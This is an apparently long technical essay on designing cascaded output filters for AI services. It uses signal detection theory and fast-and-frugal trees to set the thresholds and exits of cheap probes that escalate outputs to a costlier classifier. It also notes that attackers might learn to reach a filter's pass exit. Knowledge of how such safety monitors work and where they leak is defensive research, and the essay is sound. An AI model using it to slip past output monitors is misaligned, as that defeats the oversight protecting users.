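Reversing exits mostly changes a tree's bias rather than its sensitivity. Luan and colleagues calculated d′ for trees built from 6,006 sets of three cues, varying the cues' own d′, thresholds and correlations. When they plotted the z scores of the trees' hit rates against those of their false-alarm rates, the four trees from each set usually lay close to a straight line (average R² = 0.966), so they differed much more in bias than in sensitivity.

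The quality of the cues had the largest effect on the trees' sensitivity (d′). When the cues' average d′ rose from 0.9 to 1.5 to 2.1, the trees' average d′ rose from 1.19 to 1.96 to 2.61. The average cue d′ alone explained about 85% of the variation in the trees' sensitivity. Raising the correlation between cues from 0 to 0.6 lowered the trees' d′ from 2.17 to 1.76, because correlated cues partly repeat each other. Whether the cues had liberal, neutral or conservative thresholds hardly affected the trees' d′, but it shifted the bias of the whole tree.

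The best cue should generally come first, but order often matters less than one might expect. An ss tree flags a case if any cue does, and an nn tree only if all of them do, so order does not affect either tree's decisions. In an sn or ns tree, only the choice of the first cue matters. More generally, if all the cues from some point through the last share a kind of exit, reordering them does not change the tree's accuracy. In a five-cue snss tree, for example, the last three cues can come in any order.

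In any two-stage cascade that has the form of a fast-and-frugal tree, a pass exit at the first stage means that the system blocks an output only if both stages flag it. Swapping the stages while keeping both thresholds the same would change the amount of computation but none of the decisions. The only reason to put the filter that uses less computation first is therefore to reduce computation and delay.

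Adding weak cues to a tree doesn't make it much more accurate. Luan and colleagues compared five-cue trees with trees using only the best three of those cues, and found nearly identical sensitivity. The longer trees did allow bias to be set in finer steps.

### Which exits pay when harm is rare

Luan and colleagues tested how the exits affect payoffs by giving each correct decision 10 points and varying the penalties for errors. When the penalty was 50 points for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, the ss tree did best and sn came close. When it was 10 for both, sn and ns did best. When it was 10 for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, ss fell far behind the other three. They conclude that a designer only needs to know roughly which error is worse, and should choose liberal exits if misses are worse.

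That advice assumes that signal and noise cases are equally common, as they were in the simulations. With a penalty of 50 points for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, the best likelihood ratio β is then 1/3, which is liberal. If only one case in four is a signal, the same penalties make β equal to 1, which is neutral. If one case in ten is a signal, β is 3, the same as in the condition where false alarms had the larger penalty. At that base rate the ss tree is too liberal, even though a miss is still penalized more than a false alarm.

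The invented service, where β is about 10, is a more extreme case. Suppose it has three cheap filters instead of one, each with d′ = 2 and a neutral threshold, and their errors are independent. The costs below are per 10,000 outputs and exclude the cost of computing.

| Tree | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Filters run per harmless output | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ss | 99.6% | 40.4% | 2.55 | 4,048 |
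| sn | 95.4% | 18.0% | 1.97 | 1,845 |
| ns | 82.0% | 4.6% | 1.29 | 643 |
| nn | 59.6% | 0.4% | 1.18 | 444 |
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |

The most conservative tree, nn, has the lowest total cost from misses and false alarms, while the two liberal trees have higher total costs than using no filter. The nn tree also needs the least computing, because most harmless outputs leave at the first pass exit. When harm is rare, pass exits therefore reduce both false alarms and computing time.

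Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because filters that read the same text or the same activations will often make the same mistakes. If the three filters always agreed, the exits would make no difference, and all four trees would cost 1,745, the same as a single filter at the neutral threshold. Luan and colleagues tested correlations only up to 0.6 and assumed every pair of cues was equally correlated, but two probes on the same model may be much more correlated than a probe and a separate classifier.

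The exits also matter less than the table suggests to a developer who can adjust thresholds. If each tree's three filters share the threshold that suits that tree best, the nn tree costs 401, ns 454, ss 516 and sn 606. The ss tree's best threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless average. Its hit rate is then 67% and its false-alarm rate 1.9%, which makes it more conservative than the ns tree in the table. The rule about the first differing exit still holds, but it only compares trees whose filters keep the same thresholds, and a developer can change a threshold more easily than a physician can redefine a symptom.

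### Simple trees and fuller models

A tree loses information because it reduces each score to a yes or a no and often stops before using every cue. To measure the loss, Luan and colleagues compared trees with the ideal model of signal detection theory, which combines all the scores into one likelihood ratio. Across the 6,006 sets of cues, average d′ was 2.37 for the ideal model, 1.94 for the trees, and 1.92 for a majority vote that stops as soon as two cues agree.

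The ideal model always used three cues, the majority vote used 2.36 on average and the trees used 1.75. The trees' figure would be the same for any cues and any base rate, because it averages over all four trees. Whatever the answers to the first two cues, exactly two of the four trees go on to the second cue and exactly one goes on to the third, so the average is 1 + ½ + ¼. The number of cues a particular tree needs can be quite different, as the table for the invented service shows.

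For the invented service, the loss of information is substantial. Adding the three independent scores gives a d′ of 3.46 and a lowest possible cost of about 226, a little over half the cost of the best tree. But adding them requires running all three filters on every output.

To use the ideal model in practice, someone has to estimate the score distributions from examples. With three cues, that means estimating 18 numbers: the averages, variances and covariances for both kinds of case. A tree mainly requires finding the best cue. Luan and colleagues tested how this affects performance by starting with ten random cases, having each model classify a new one, then adding that case to the data and re-estimating everything. The trees did almost as well with 20 cases as with 2,000. The ideal model did worse than the trees on small samples and overtook them at about 200 cases.

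A model that also calculates when to stop checking cues needs even more data. Optimal sequential sampling, which builds on the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, updates a likelihood ratio after each cue and stops when the evidence is strong enough either way. When each check carried a penalty, it needed roughly 800 cases to match the better trees if both errors were equally bad, and roughly 1,500 if misses were penalised more heavily. Both figures come from one set of three cues, because the calculations took ten computers more than three weeks. The comparison also somewhat favours the trees, because it includes only the two whose exits suit the penalties.

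Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, explain why simple rules can outperform complex ones on small samples. A model's prediction error includes an irreducible part and two parts that depend on the model, bias and variance. Bias here means systematic error, not the position of a threshold. Variance is the error that arises because a different sample would have produced different estimates. A simple rule tends to have more bias but less variance.

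More data reduces variance, so the advantage of simple rules shrinks as samples grow. Wang and colleagues describe this for take-the-best, a related rule that compares two objects by the first cue on which they differ. In 20 real tasks, take-the-best predicted better than multiple regression on average. Its lead was largest where there were few cases per cue, and regression overtakes it with enough data.

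Woike and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 medical data sets. The most thorough method was to look up how often patients with exactly the same combination of symptoms had the disease. This is the best possible method for patients already in the records, but it generally did worse than fast-and-frugal trees on new patients, because some combinations appear in the records only a few times or not at all.

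For output filters, this argument matters less if the examples can be synthetic. A developer can have a language model write thousands of harmful texts, far more than the 200 or even the 1,500 cases at which the fuller models caught up, so small samples are then no reason to prefer a tree. Real harmful outputs are harder to collect. Half of the 200 simulated cases were signals, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the service would have to label about a million outputs to find 100 real harmful ones.

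Synthetic examples may also differ from what attackers write. The simulations don't cover this problem, because every new case came from the same distributions as the training cases. A tree has fewer estimates to get wrong than a fuller model, so it might hold up better when attackers change tactics. It might also fail completely if attackers learned to reach its first pass exit.

### Choosing the exits from data

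*FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) presents a free software package that builds trees from labelled examples. Its default method has five steps.

1. For each cue, it tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the correct-pass rate.
2. It ranks the cues by balanced accuracy and keeps the best four.
3. It builds a tree for each of the eight possible sets of exits.
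4. It removes later cues that too few cases reach, by default fewer than 10% of them.
5. It selects the tree with the highest weighted accuracy.

Weighted accuracy is *w* × hit rate + (1 − *w*) × correct-pass rate, where the user chooses *w*. Phillips and colleagues suggest a *w* above 0.5 for tasks such as airport screening, where missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless bag. But the formula uses rates, so the weight has to include the base rate as well as the costs. With *b* for the base rate, the choice that minimizes expected cost is

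*w* = (*b* × cost of a miss) ÷ [*b* × cost of a miss + (1 − *b*) × cost of a false alarm].

For the invented service, *w* is 1,000 ÷ 10,999, or about 0.09. With the three filters at neutral thresholds, the nn tree scores highest at this weight. At the default weight of 0.5, sn and ns would tie, and both would score higher than nn.

The package was not designed for rare events, and some of its defaults would handle them badly. In Anthropic's trial, the second classifier received about 5.5% of the traffic, so if a developer gave the package a representative sample of such traffic, the 10% rule would remove the second stage. The developer can change this setting, or train on a sample with more harmful outputs and correct *w* for the real base rate.

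The cost of checking a cue doesn't influence the tree either. In the package's example on heart disease, the first cue is a scan that costs $102.90, and the second is the type of chest pain, which costs $1 to record. Using the tree costs about $123 per patient, compared with about $300 for checking all the cues. Phillips and colleagues note that the first two cues are about equally accurate, so swapping them would probably make the tree much cheaper with little loss. An output filter built this way might start with the most expensive classifier because it is the most accurate.

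Phillips and colleagues tested the package on ten public data sets, splitting each into training and testing halves 100 times. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.83 for the trees, 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.83 for random forests, which combine the votes of many larger decision trees. Support vector machines crashed on two of the data sets and averaged 0.86 on the other eight, where the trees averaged 0.85. The trees needed only 1.76 cues per case on average. On 11 medical and veterinary data sets, Martignon and colleagues found that simple trees did slightly worse than naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from all cues as if they were independent.

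These results are weak evidence about rare harm. The lowest base rate among the ten data sets was 10%, and Phillips and colleagues measured only balanced accuracy, which weights both error rates equally. They don't claim that the results hold for other weights. Relative to the other methods, the trees also did worst on the largest data set (17,895 cases). They scored 0.96 while most other methods scored 0.99, so their average error rate was about four times as high. This fits the argument that simple trees lose their advantage when data is plentiful. For the invented service, a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 1% would add about 300 units of cost per 10,000 outputs.

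Trees also do badly when many cues each carry a little evidence. Phillips and colleagues give the example of ten equally weak cues whose sum predicts the outcome well. A tree that stops after two or three of them misses most of the evidence, while logistic regression can use it all. The activations inside a language model may well be like this, since a linear probe adds up many of them to produce one score. A tree that checked activations one at a time would make a poor filter. It makes more sense to use the output of a classifier as each cue, because the classifier has already combined the weak evidence.

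## Which way the cheap filter's exit should point, and how strict it should be

The designer of a two-stage cascade has to choose which exits to give the cheap filter and set a threshold for each. The same filter, with the same traffic and costs, needs a very different threshold when it escalates than when it works alone.

### Three layouts for the first stage

If the first stage has only a pass exit, the system blocks an output only if both stages flag it. This layout is conservative because its hit rate and false-alarm rate can't be higher than the second stage's. If the first stage has only a block exit, as with a blocklist of forbidden strings in front of a classifier, a flag from either stage blocks the output. This layout is liberal because neither rate can be lower than the second stage's.

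Both of these are fast-and-frugal trees, unlike the third layout, in which the first stage has both exits and escalates only uncertain cases.

Medicine has names for all three layouts. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists them as "believe the negative", "believe the positive" and "believe the extreme". Its example of "believe the negative" is screening for latent tuberculosis, where only people with a positive skin test go on to a blood test.

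*HydroJEV* (2026), a system that looks for cyberattacks and faults in water networks, uses a pass exit. A fast screen classifies each stretch of sensor data and settles the case only if its verdict is benign. The stated reason is that the most serious error is to dismiss a real attack or fault as harmless. This supports making a pass exit cautious more than it supports having one, because a stage that can only release cases can miss an attack but can't raise a final false alarm. One version of the system adds this caution by accepting a benign verdict only when a second method agrees.

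*RuntimeTickets* (2026) tests two scanners that use block exits. They check skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Each scanner first runs a static analysis, which withholds suspicious packages, and passes the rest to a language model, which can withhold more. On 60 matched pairs of packages, one scanner missed 18.3% of the harmful ones and withheld 20.0% of the harmless ones. The other missed 1.7% of the harmful ones but withheld 53.3% of the harmless ones. The language model can't release packages that the static analysis has withheld, so it can only add to the false alarms.

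The best layout depends on how common the condition is. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, work this out for two blood tests for prostate cancer. Requiring both tests to be positive catches 46% of cancers and clears 87% of healthy men, while requiring only one catches 96% and clears 31%. They assume that treating a sick man does about 2.85 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, and under that assumption the best policy changes with the probability of cancer before testing.

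| Probability of cancer before testing | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | Neither test nor treat |
| 12% to 27% | Treat if both tests are positive |
| 27% to 44% | Use one test alone |
| 44% to 63% | Treat if either test is positive |
| Above 63% | Treat without testing |

The costs are the same in every row. Treatment requires more evidence as the probability falls, and a pass exit suits low probabilities.

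### When a second check is worth its cost

The best threshold for escalating depends on the cost *k* of one second-stage check and on that stage's hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*.

Consider the outputs that get one particular score from the cheap filter. Escalating a harmless output costs *k*, plus the cost of a false alarm in the share *f* of cases where the second stage wrongly blocks it. Escalating a harmful output also costs *k*, but it avoids a miss in the share *h* of cases. With *b* for the base rate, escalation pays when

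*b* × harmful height × (*h* × cost of a miss − *k*) > (1 − *b*) × harmless height × (*k* + *f* × cost of a false alarm).

The filter should therefore escalate when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β₁ = [(*k* + *f* × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (*h* × cost of a miss − *k*)] × [(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*].

This assumes that the two stages err independently within each class, so that *h* and *f* don't depend on the cheap filter's score. If the stages tend to make the same mistakes, the second stage is worth less than the formula implies.

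Doctors have used a form of this result for decades. Böttcher and Felder trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who defined a test threshold, the probability of disease below which a test isn't worth its cost and risk. Converting that probability to odds and dividing by the odds before any evidence gives β₁. Pauker and Kassirer also defined a test-treatment threshold, above which a doctor should treat without testing. In a filter, this corresponds to the point above which blocking immediately is better than escalating.

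In the invented service, suppose a second check costs 0.01 units, a hundredth of the cost of a false alarm, and the second stage has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Then β₁ is 0.011 ÷ 949.99 × 9,999, or about 0.12, compared with about 10 when the cheap filter worked alone.

A ratio below 1 means that the filter should escalate an output unless there is evidence that it is harmless. An average unfiltered output carries 0.1 units of expected harm, and a check prevents 95% of that, or 0.095 units. Escalating a harmless output costs 0.011 units. Checking an average output is therefore worthwhile, and the filter should release an output only if its score is at least 8.6 times as likely for a harmless output as for a harmful one.

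With d′ = 2, the best threshold is 0.08 standard deviations below the harmless average. The filter then escalates 98% of harmful outputs and 53% of harmless ones. If the same filter worked alone, it should flag only 44% of harmful outputs and 1.6% of harmless ones.

### What each layout costs

A block exit needs a formula of its own. Blocking a harmless output costs a false alarm but saves the check and the small risk that the second stage would have blocked the output anyway. Blocking a harmful output saves the check and removes the risk that the second stage would have missed it. The first stage should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds

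β₂ = [((1 − *f*) × cost of a false alarm − *k*) ÷ ((1 − *h*) × cost of a miss + *k*)] × [(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*].

For the invented service, β₂ is about 198, which puts the threshold 3.64 standard deviations above the harmless average. Blocking immediately requires much stronger evidence than it did without a second stage, because the second stage would catch most harmful outputs anyway. At this threshold, the first stage blocks 5% of harmful outputs and about 1 in 7,400 harmless ones.

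The table gives expected costs per 10,000 outputs, with the best thresholds for each layout. It leaves out the cost of running the cheap filter.

| Layout | Misses | Second checks | Final false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone | 560 | 0 | 157 | 717 |
| Second stage on everything | 50 | 100 | 10 | 160 |
| Pass exit only | 68 | 53 | 5 | 126 |
| Block exit only | 47 | 100 | 11 | 159 |
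| Both exits | 65 | 53 | 7 | 125 |

The pass exit cuts the total by about a fifth compared with checking everything. It lets through slightly more harm, but it avoids nearly half of the second checks and half of the final false alarms. The block exit saves about 1 unit. It can't save much computing because very few outputs look harmful enough for it to remove. Even a perfect block exit would keep just 1 output in 10,000 from reaching the second stage. Adding a block exit to the pass exit also saves about 1 unit, which would hardly justify maintaining and testing another threshold.

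Reusing a threshold in a role it wasn't chosen for is expensive. If a developer keeps the threshold that was best for the cheap filter alone and sends its flags to the second stage, the cascade costs 584 units instead of 126, because the first stage releases 56% of harmful outputs without a second check. Using the same threshold for a block exit brings the total to about 293, nearly twice the cost of having no first stage.

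Developers who work with a false-alarm budget can make the same mistake. Cunningham and colleagues set their systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, but that limit applies to refusals by the whole system. If the developer of the invented service instead allowed the first stage to escalate only 0.1% of harmless outputs, the cascade would cost 869 units, almost the same as blocking those outputs directly.

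Escalating too much is safer than escalating too little. Escalating 80% of harmless outputs instead of 53% raises the total cost from 126 to 140, and escalating everything raises it to 160. Escalating only 30% raises it to about 150, and only 10% raises it to 285. A developer who is unsure of the filter's d′ or the cost of a miss should therefore choose a threshold that escalates more outputs, as long as the second stage can handle the load.

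### A better filter or a dearer check

With d′ = 3, β₁ is still 0.12, because its formula doesn't contain d′, but the best threshold rises to 0.78 standard deviations above the harmless average. The filter then escalates 98.7% of harmful outputs and only 22% of harmless ones. The total cost of the pass-exit cascade falls from 126 to about 87, mostly because fewer checks are run. With d′ = 4, the filter escalates about 7% of harmless outputs and the total cost is 63. This escalation rate is close to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated in its trial, but at d′ = 2 a rate that low would make the total cost much higher than it needs to be.

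Improving the cheap filter further can't bring the total below 50, because the second stage would still miss 5% of the harmful outputs it received.

A block exit also helps more when the filter is more sensitive. With d′ = 3, adding one to the pass-exit cascade lowers the total from about 87 to 72. The first stage can then block 40% of harmful outputs while wrongly blocking about 1 in 1,800 harmless ones, and it catches some harmful outputs that the second stage would have missed. The gain therefore depends heavily on the two stages making different mistakes. Anthropic's cascade gets some of this benefit without a block exit because its final decision combines both scores.

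That arrangement suits the evidence on Anthropic's probes. In tests against attackers, Cunningham and colleagues found that their best linear probe did almost as well as a classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Those extra flags only use some more computing if the probe's stage escalates requests, but if it blocked them, each flag would mean refusing a chemist or biologist with a harmless request.

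The price of a check strongly affects the threshold. The next table shows the threshold at different prices for the cheap filter with d′ = 2.

| Cost of one check | β₁ | Harmful escalated | Harmless escalated | Total with pass exit | Second stage on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 82% | 68 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 98% | 53% | 126 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 83% | 15% | 361 | 1,060 |

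If second-stage checks are very cheap, the first stage saves little, and a developer could reasonably leave it out. At 0.1 units per check, running the second stage on everything costs more than having no filter, but a cascade still cuts the cost by almost two-thirds. If a check costs as much as a false alarm, as it might when a person has to read the output, the cascade would cost 740 units, compared with 717 for letting the cheap filter block by itself.

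### Where to put the uncertain middle

Developers who use both exits often centre the uncertain band on the filter's decision threshold. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that starts as a linear probe and can add up to four more layers of calculation that account for how the activations interact. After each layer, it converts the running total into a score between 0 and 1. It stops if the score is below τ or above 1 − τ, where the developer picks τ, and otherwise calculates the next layer. With τ = 0.1, for example, the uncertain band runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

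A symmetric band treats the two kinds of early mistake as equally bad. Kramár and colleagues call this method simple but suboptimal, and let the two thresholds vary separately, choosing them on validation data. They give a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The invented service happens to have almost the same 10-to-1 ratio between the first two, with weights of 9,999 and 1,000.

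Suppose the service's cheap filter was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so that a score of 0.5 means a likelihood ratio of 1. The best band runs from 0.10 to 0.995. A symmetric band from 0.1 to 0.9 has nearly the right lower limit, but its upper limit lets the first stage block outputs with a likelihood ratio of only 9. This raises the total cost from 125 units to 281, and almost all of the increase comes from final false alarms. The best symmetric band costs about 149 units, because its high upper limit forces the lower limit so low that the pass exit releases few outputs.

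The problem is worse if the scores are true probabilities of harm in real traffic. The service should then release anything below about 1 in 86,000, block anything above about 1 in 52, and check everything in between. If it instead treated scores from 0.35 to 0.65 as "uncertain", it would release 99.95% of harmful outputs, because hardly any output in this service has at least a 35% chance of being harmful.

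*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a related problem in a system whose first classifiers can run on ordinary processors. The system escalates texts whose scores fall within a fixed margin of the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, widening the margin escalates more texts and reduces the number of harmful ones missed. When the threshold for one kind of content moves to 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates only scores from 0.10 to 0.20, but a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30. This removes the pass exit, and the second stage takes up most of the running time. The paper recommends resetting the margin for each kind of content. Setting the upper and lower limits separately would be better still.

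Designers also need to decide what happens when the first stage fails to return a score. *HydroJEV* sends such cases to the second stage, whereas the scanners in *RuntimeTickets* withhold any package they can't fully analyse. The invented service should escalate these cases, because it has to treat an output without a score as average, and average outputs are worth checking.

### Tuning the exits to unequal costs

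Two stages can form only two fast-and-frugal trees, so reversing the first stage's exit shifts a cascade's bias in a single jump. Changing a threshold can adjust the bias more finely because a threshold can take any value, as Luan and colleagues point out.

The two trees are equivalent when the first stage never uses its exit, because the second stage then runs on everything. This happens when a pass exit's threshold is so liberal that it releases nothing, or a block exit's threshold is so strict that it blocks nothing. Once the first stage uses its exit, a pass exit can only make the system more conservative than the second stage alone, and a block exit can only make it more liberal.

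The next table shows how the invented service's results change with the cost of a miss. Each cascade uses its best thresholds, and each check still costs 0.01 units.

| Cost of a miss | Harmless outputs escalated with pass exit only | Pass exit only | Block exit only | Both exits | Second stage on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 37 | 115 | 37 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 126 | 159 | 125 | 160 |
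| 10,000 | 89% | 604 | 517 | 511 | 610 |

The pass-exit cascade adjusts to costlier misses mostly through its threshold. When the cost of a miss rises a hundredfold, the share of harmless outputs that the filter escalates rises from 14% to 89%, but the exit still points the same way. The direction should change only when a miss costs more than about 3,500 units. Above that, the second stage's own misses cost so much that it is worth letting the cheap filter block some outputs too, although this raises the final false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.7% when a miss costs 10,000 units.

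A block exit still saves almost no computing at that point, since more than 99% of outputs go on to the second stage. It helps only by catching harmful outputs that the second stage would have missed. If both stages missed the same harmful outputs, a block exit would add nothing, and a developer worried about misses would do better to improve the second stage or lower its threshold. Where harm is rare and the second stage is good, a developer can therefore normally keep the pass exit and set its threshold according to how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

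In a similar case from medicine, Böttcher and Felder compare three tests for colorectal cancer at a probability of 2%: a stool test for blood, a stool test that also looks for DNA, and a colonoscopy. The best rule depends on the ratio of the benefit of treating a sick person to the harm of treating a healthy one. Below 2.33, all three tests should be positive before treatment. Between 2.33 and 20, two positive stool tests are enough, and above 20 the stool test for blood is best used alone. As missing a cancer becomes more harmful, the best sequence uses fewer tests and leads to treatment more readily. But within the range they consider relevant, it is never best to use several tests and treat if any one of them is positive.

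### When a block exit earns its place

A block exit makes sense when a match is nearly conclusive. For example, the first stage could look for exact copies of texts that experts have judged dangerous. This check might catch only 1% of harmful outputs. To meet the required likelihood ratio of 198, it would have to match fewer than about 1 in 20,000 harmless outputs, which is realistic for long passages. A second classifier would add little, since experts have already reviewed the text.

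If a list of suspicious words matched 30% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio would be 30. That is ample reason to escalate a matching output, but well short of what blocking it requires. Some harmless outputs, such as a safety leaflet that names a dozen poisons, would also match.

Speed is another reason, because an answer may continue to stream or an agent may take an irreversible action while the second stage is running. If half of the harm from a bad output happened before the second check finished, β₂ would fall from 198 to about 19. The first stage should then immediately block 32% of harmful outputs, along with 0.7% of harmless ones. The alternative, pausing the output during the check, avoids the early harm but delays every output that the first stage escalates, which would be more than half of the traffic at the liberal threshold calculated above. Pausing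 is more attractive for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending payments, than for ordinary text.

Block exits also become useful where harm is common. If 1 in 100 outputs were harmful, as might happen among accounts that a developer already suspects, β₂ would be about 2 instead of 198. The cheap filter should then block 75% of harmful outputs and 9% of harmless ones without a second check. A pass exit would be nearly useless, because it could safely release less than 1% of the harmless outputs. A developer who can separate out such accounts could therefore use the same two filters throughout, with a block exit for the suspected accounts and a pass exit for all others.

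## How errors, evidence and computing costs combine across stages

The cost estimates for the invented service's cascades assume that the two stages make independent errors and that the second stage doesn't use the first stage's score. But filters that read the same text often make the same mistakes, and a developer can use the first score in the second stage. Both affect the system's error rates, and therefore where to set the thresholds.

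### Why false alarms shrink faster than hits

When any stage can pass an output on its own, the system blocks only the outputs that every stage flags. If the stages err independently, the system's hit rate is the product of their hit rates, and its false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates.

The best-known example is the face-finding program in Viola and Jones's *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (2001), which checks every position and size at which a face could appear in a picture. A typical picture has about 50,000 of these windows and at most a few dozen faces, so this program is also looking for something rare. Viola and Jones calculate that ten stages, each with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, would together catch 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces. They would wrongly flag 0.30¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, of the other windows, which is about one false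 alarm in every three or four pictures.

A stage in such a cascade therefore needs a very high hit rate but can have a high false-alarm rate. Viola and Jones built a first stage from just two features, which compare the brightness of the eyes with that of the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. They lowered its threshold until it caught every face in a validation set, with a false-alarm rate of 40%. This stage removes most of the image windows, using about 60 processor instructions on each, but it raises too many false alarms to serve as a face detector on its own.

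When miss rates are small, the combined rate is close to their sum. Two stages that miss 2% and 5% of harmful outputs miss 6.9% together. In the invented service, the pass-exit cascade with the best threshold costs 126 units per 10,000 outputs, and only 5 of those units come from final false alarms. A third stage with a pass exit and a hit rate of 95% could save at most those 5 units and would add about 47 units in misses. A service with a good second stage therefore has little reason to add a third. Long cascades suit face detection because each stage is weak and the program has to reject tens of thousands of windows per picture.

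### When two stages make the same mistakes

Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on the image windows that reach it. Multiplying these rates gives the exact overall rates for the cascade, whether or not the stages err independently. The calculation goes wrong when a developer tests each filter separately on ordinary traffic and multiplies the results.

Suppose two stages each have a hit rate of 95% on all harmful outputs, and their false-alarm rates on all harmless outputs are 10% and 0.1%. The table shows the cascade's results when the stages' errors overlap as little as possible, as much as expected by chance, or as much as possible. The last row gives the cost of errors per 10,000 outputs in the invented service.

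| | No overlap | Independent | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the cascade | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate of the cascade | 0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Cost of errors | 100 | 98 | 60 |

Overlap between the two stages' errors raises the hit rate, because a harmful output that both stages miss counts as one miss instead of two. It also raises the false-alarm rate, because the second stage clears fewer of the harmless outputs that the first one wrongly escalated. With full overlap, the cascade makes the same decisions that the second stage would make if it checked everything, so the first stage saves computing without changing the decisions.

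In the invented service, overlap is a net benefit at these thresholds because it cuts the cost of misses by 47.5 units and adds only 9 units of false alarms. It would be a net loss if a miss cost less than about 190 units. The cost would be lowest, at 50 units, if the two stages missed the same harmful outputs but raised false alarms on different harmless ones. With a block exit, where a flag from either stage is enough to block an output, overlap instead reduces hits, from 99.75% of harmful outputs for two independent stages to 95% for two that always agree.

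The stages' errors usually overlap because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose 1% of harmless outputs resemble harmful ones, such as chemistry lessons or reports on old computer viruses. The first stage escalates all of these look-alikes and 9% of the other harmless outputs. The second stage flags 5% of the look-alikes and 0.05% of the rest. The stages' overall false-alarm rates are then about 10% and 0.1%, and their errors are independent within each group. But the cascade's false-alarm rate is about 0.055%, more than five times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

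The correlation coefficient between the two filters' flags is a poor guide to this problem. In the full-overlap case above, the correlation on harmless outputs is only 0.09, because the first filter flags a hundred times as many outputs as the second. A developer might conclude from this that the filters were nearly independent. Measuring how often the second stage flags harmless outputs that the first has escalated is safer. That rate would be 1% with full overlap and 0.1% with independence.

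Viola and Jones observed the same effect in their face detector. The image windows that pass the first stage are harder to classify than typical ones, so later stages have higher false-alarm rates at a given hit rate. Viola and Jones therefore trained each later stage on the same faces but new counterexamples, taken from the windows that earlier stages had wrongly flagged. A developer of output filters can likewise train the second classifier on the harmless outputs that the first one escalates. This is meant to reduce the overlap in false alarms, which is the harmful kind of overlap.

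### What a cascade costs to run

For two stages, the average computing cost per output is

cost of the first stage + escalated share × cost of the second stage.

If *b* is the base rate of harmful outputs, the share of outputs escalated is *b* × the first stage's hit rate + (1 − *b*) × its false-alarm rate. When harm is rare, this share is very close to the false-alarm rate. A more liberal first-stage threshold therefore adds computation mainly through the extra harmless outputs it escalates, and very little through the extra harmful ones it catches.

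If escalated outputs are longer than average, using the share of outputs escalated in the formula underestimates the compute the second stage needs. The formula should use the share of text escalated instead.

The cascade uses less computing than running the second stage on everything as long as the escalated share is below

1 − (cost of the first stage ÷ cost of the second stage).

A first stage that uses a tenth as much compute as the second saves compute, compared with running the second stage on every output, if it escalates fewer than 90% of outputs. If it uses 60% as much, it must escalate fewer than 40%. For a probe, the limit is close to 100%. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probe has less than a ten-thousandth of the computing cost of a language-model classifier. One of their cascades had a lower error on test data than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of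 the computing cost. Nearly all of the cascade's computing cost came from the prompts the probe escalated.

This limit accounts only for computing costs. Suppose that in the invented service the first stage costs 0.001 units per output and the second 0.01, with the rates from the table above and independent errors. Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cascade adds 0.00475 units of misses per output and saves 0.0009 units of false alarms. The net increase equals 38% of the cost of a second-stage check, so the break-even share of outputs escalated falls from 90% to about 51%. The cascade is still clearly worthwhile because the first stage escalates only 10% of outputs.

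Each additional stage adds its own computation, multiplied by the share of outputs that reach it, to the average per output. If ten stages require equal computation and each escalates 30% of harmless cases, a harmless case goes through an average of only 1.4 stages. Viola and Jones compared a single classifier that used 200 features with a cascade of ten classifiers that used 20 each. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast.

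Viola and Jones's companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, describes a way to train stages that escalate fewer windows without missing more faces. Their training method, AdaBoost, adds one feature per round and gives extra weight to the examples that the classifier still gets wrong. To make misses count *k* times as much as false alarms, they gave faces more weight, and this worked better when they spread the extra weight evenly over all the rounds. When they applied it all at the start, it affected only the choice of the first feature, and later rounds treated both errors alike. At a hit rate of 99%, spreading the weight cut the false-alarm rate of a small classifier by about 20%, which in a cascade would mean about 20% fewer windows for the next stage. In a full detector with 38 stages, it halved the number of false alarms at a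 hit rate of 91%. That detector ran fewer than two stages per window on average.

The result suggests that the unequal costs of misses and false alarms should be used to train a filter as well as to set its threshold. Moving the threshold after training can reach any hit rate, but the filter may have learned features that poorly separate the cases near the new threshold.

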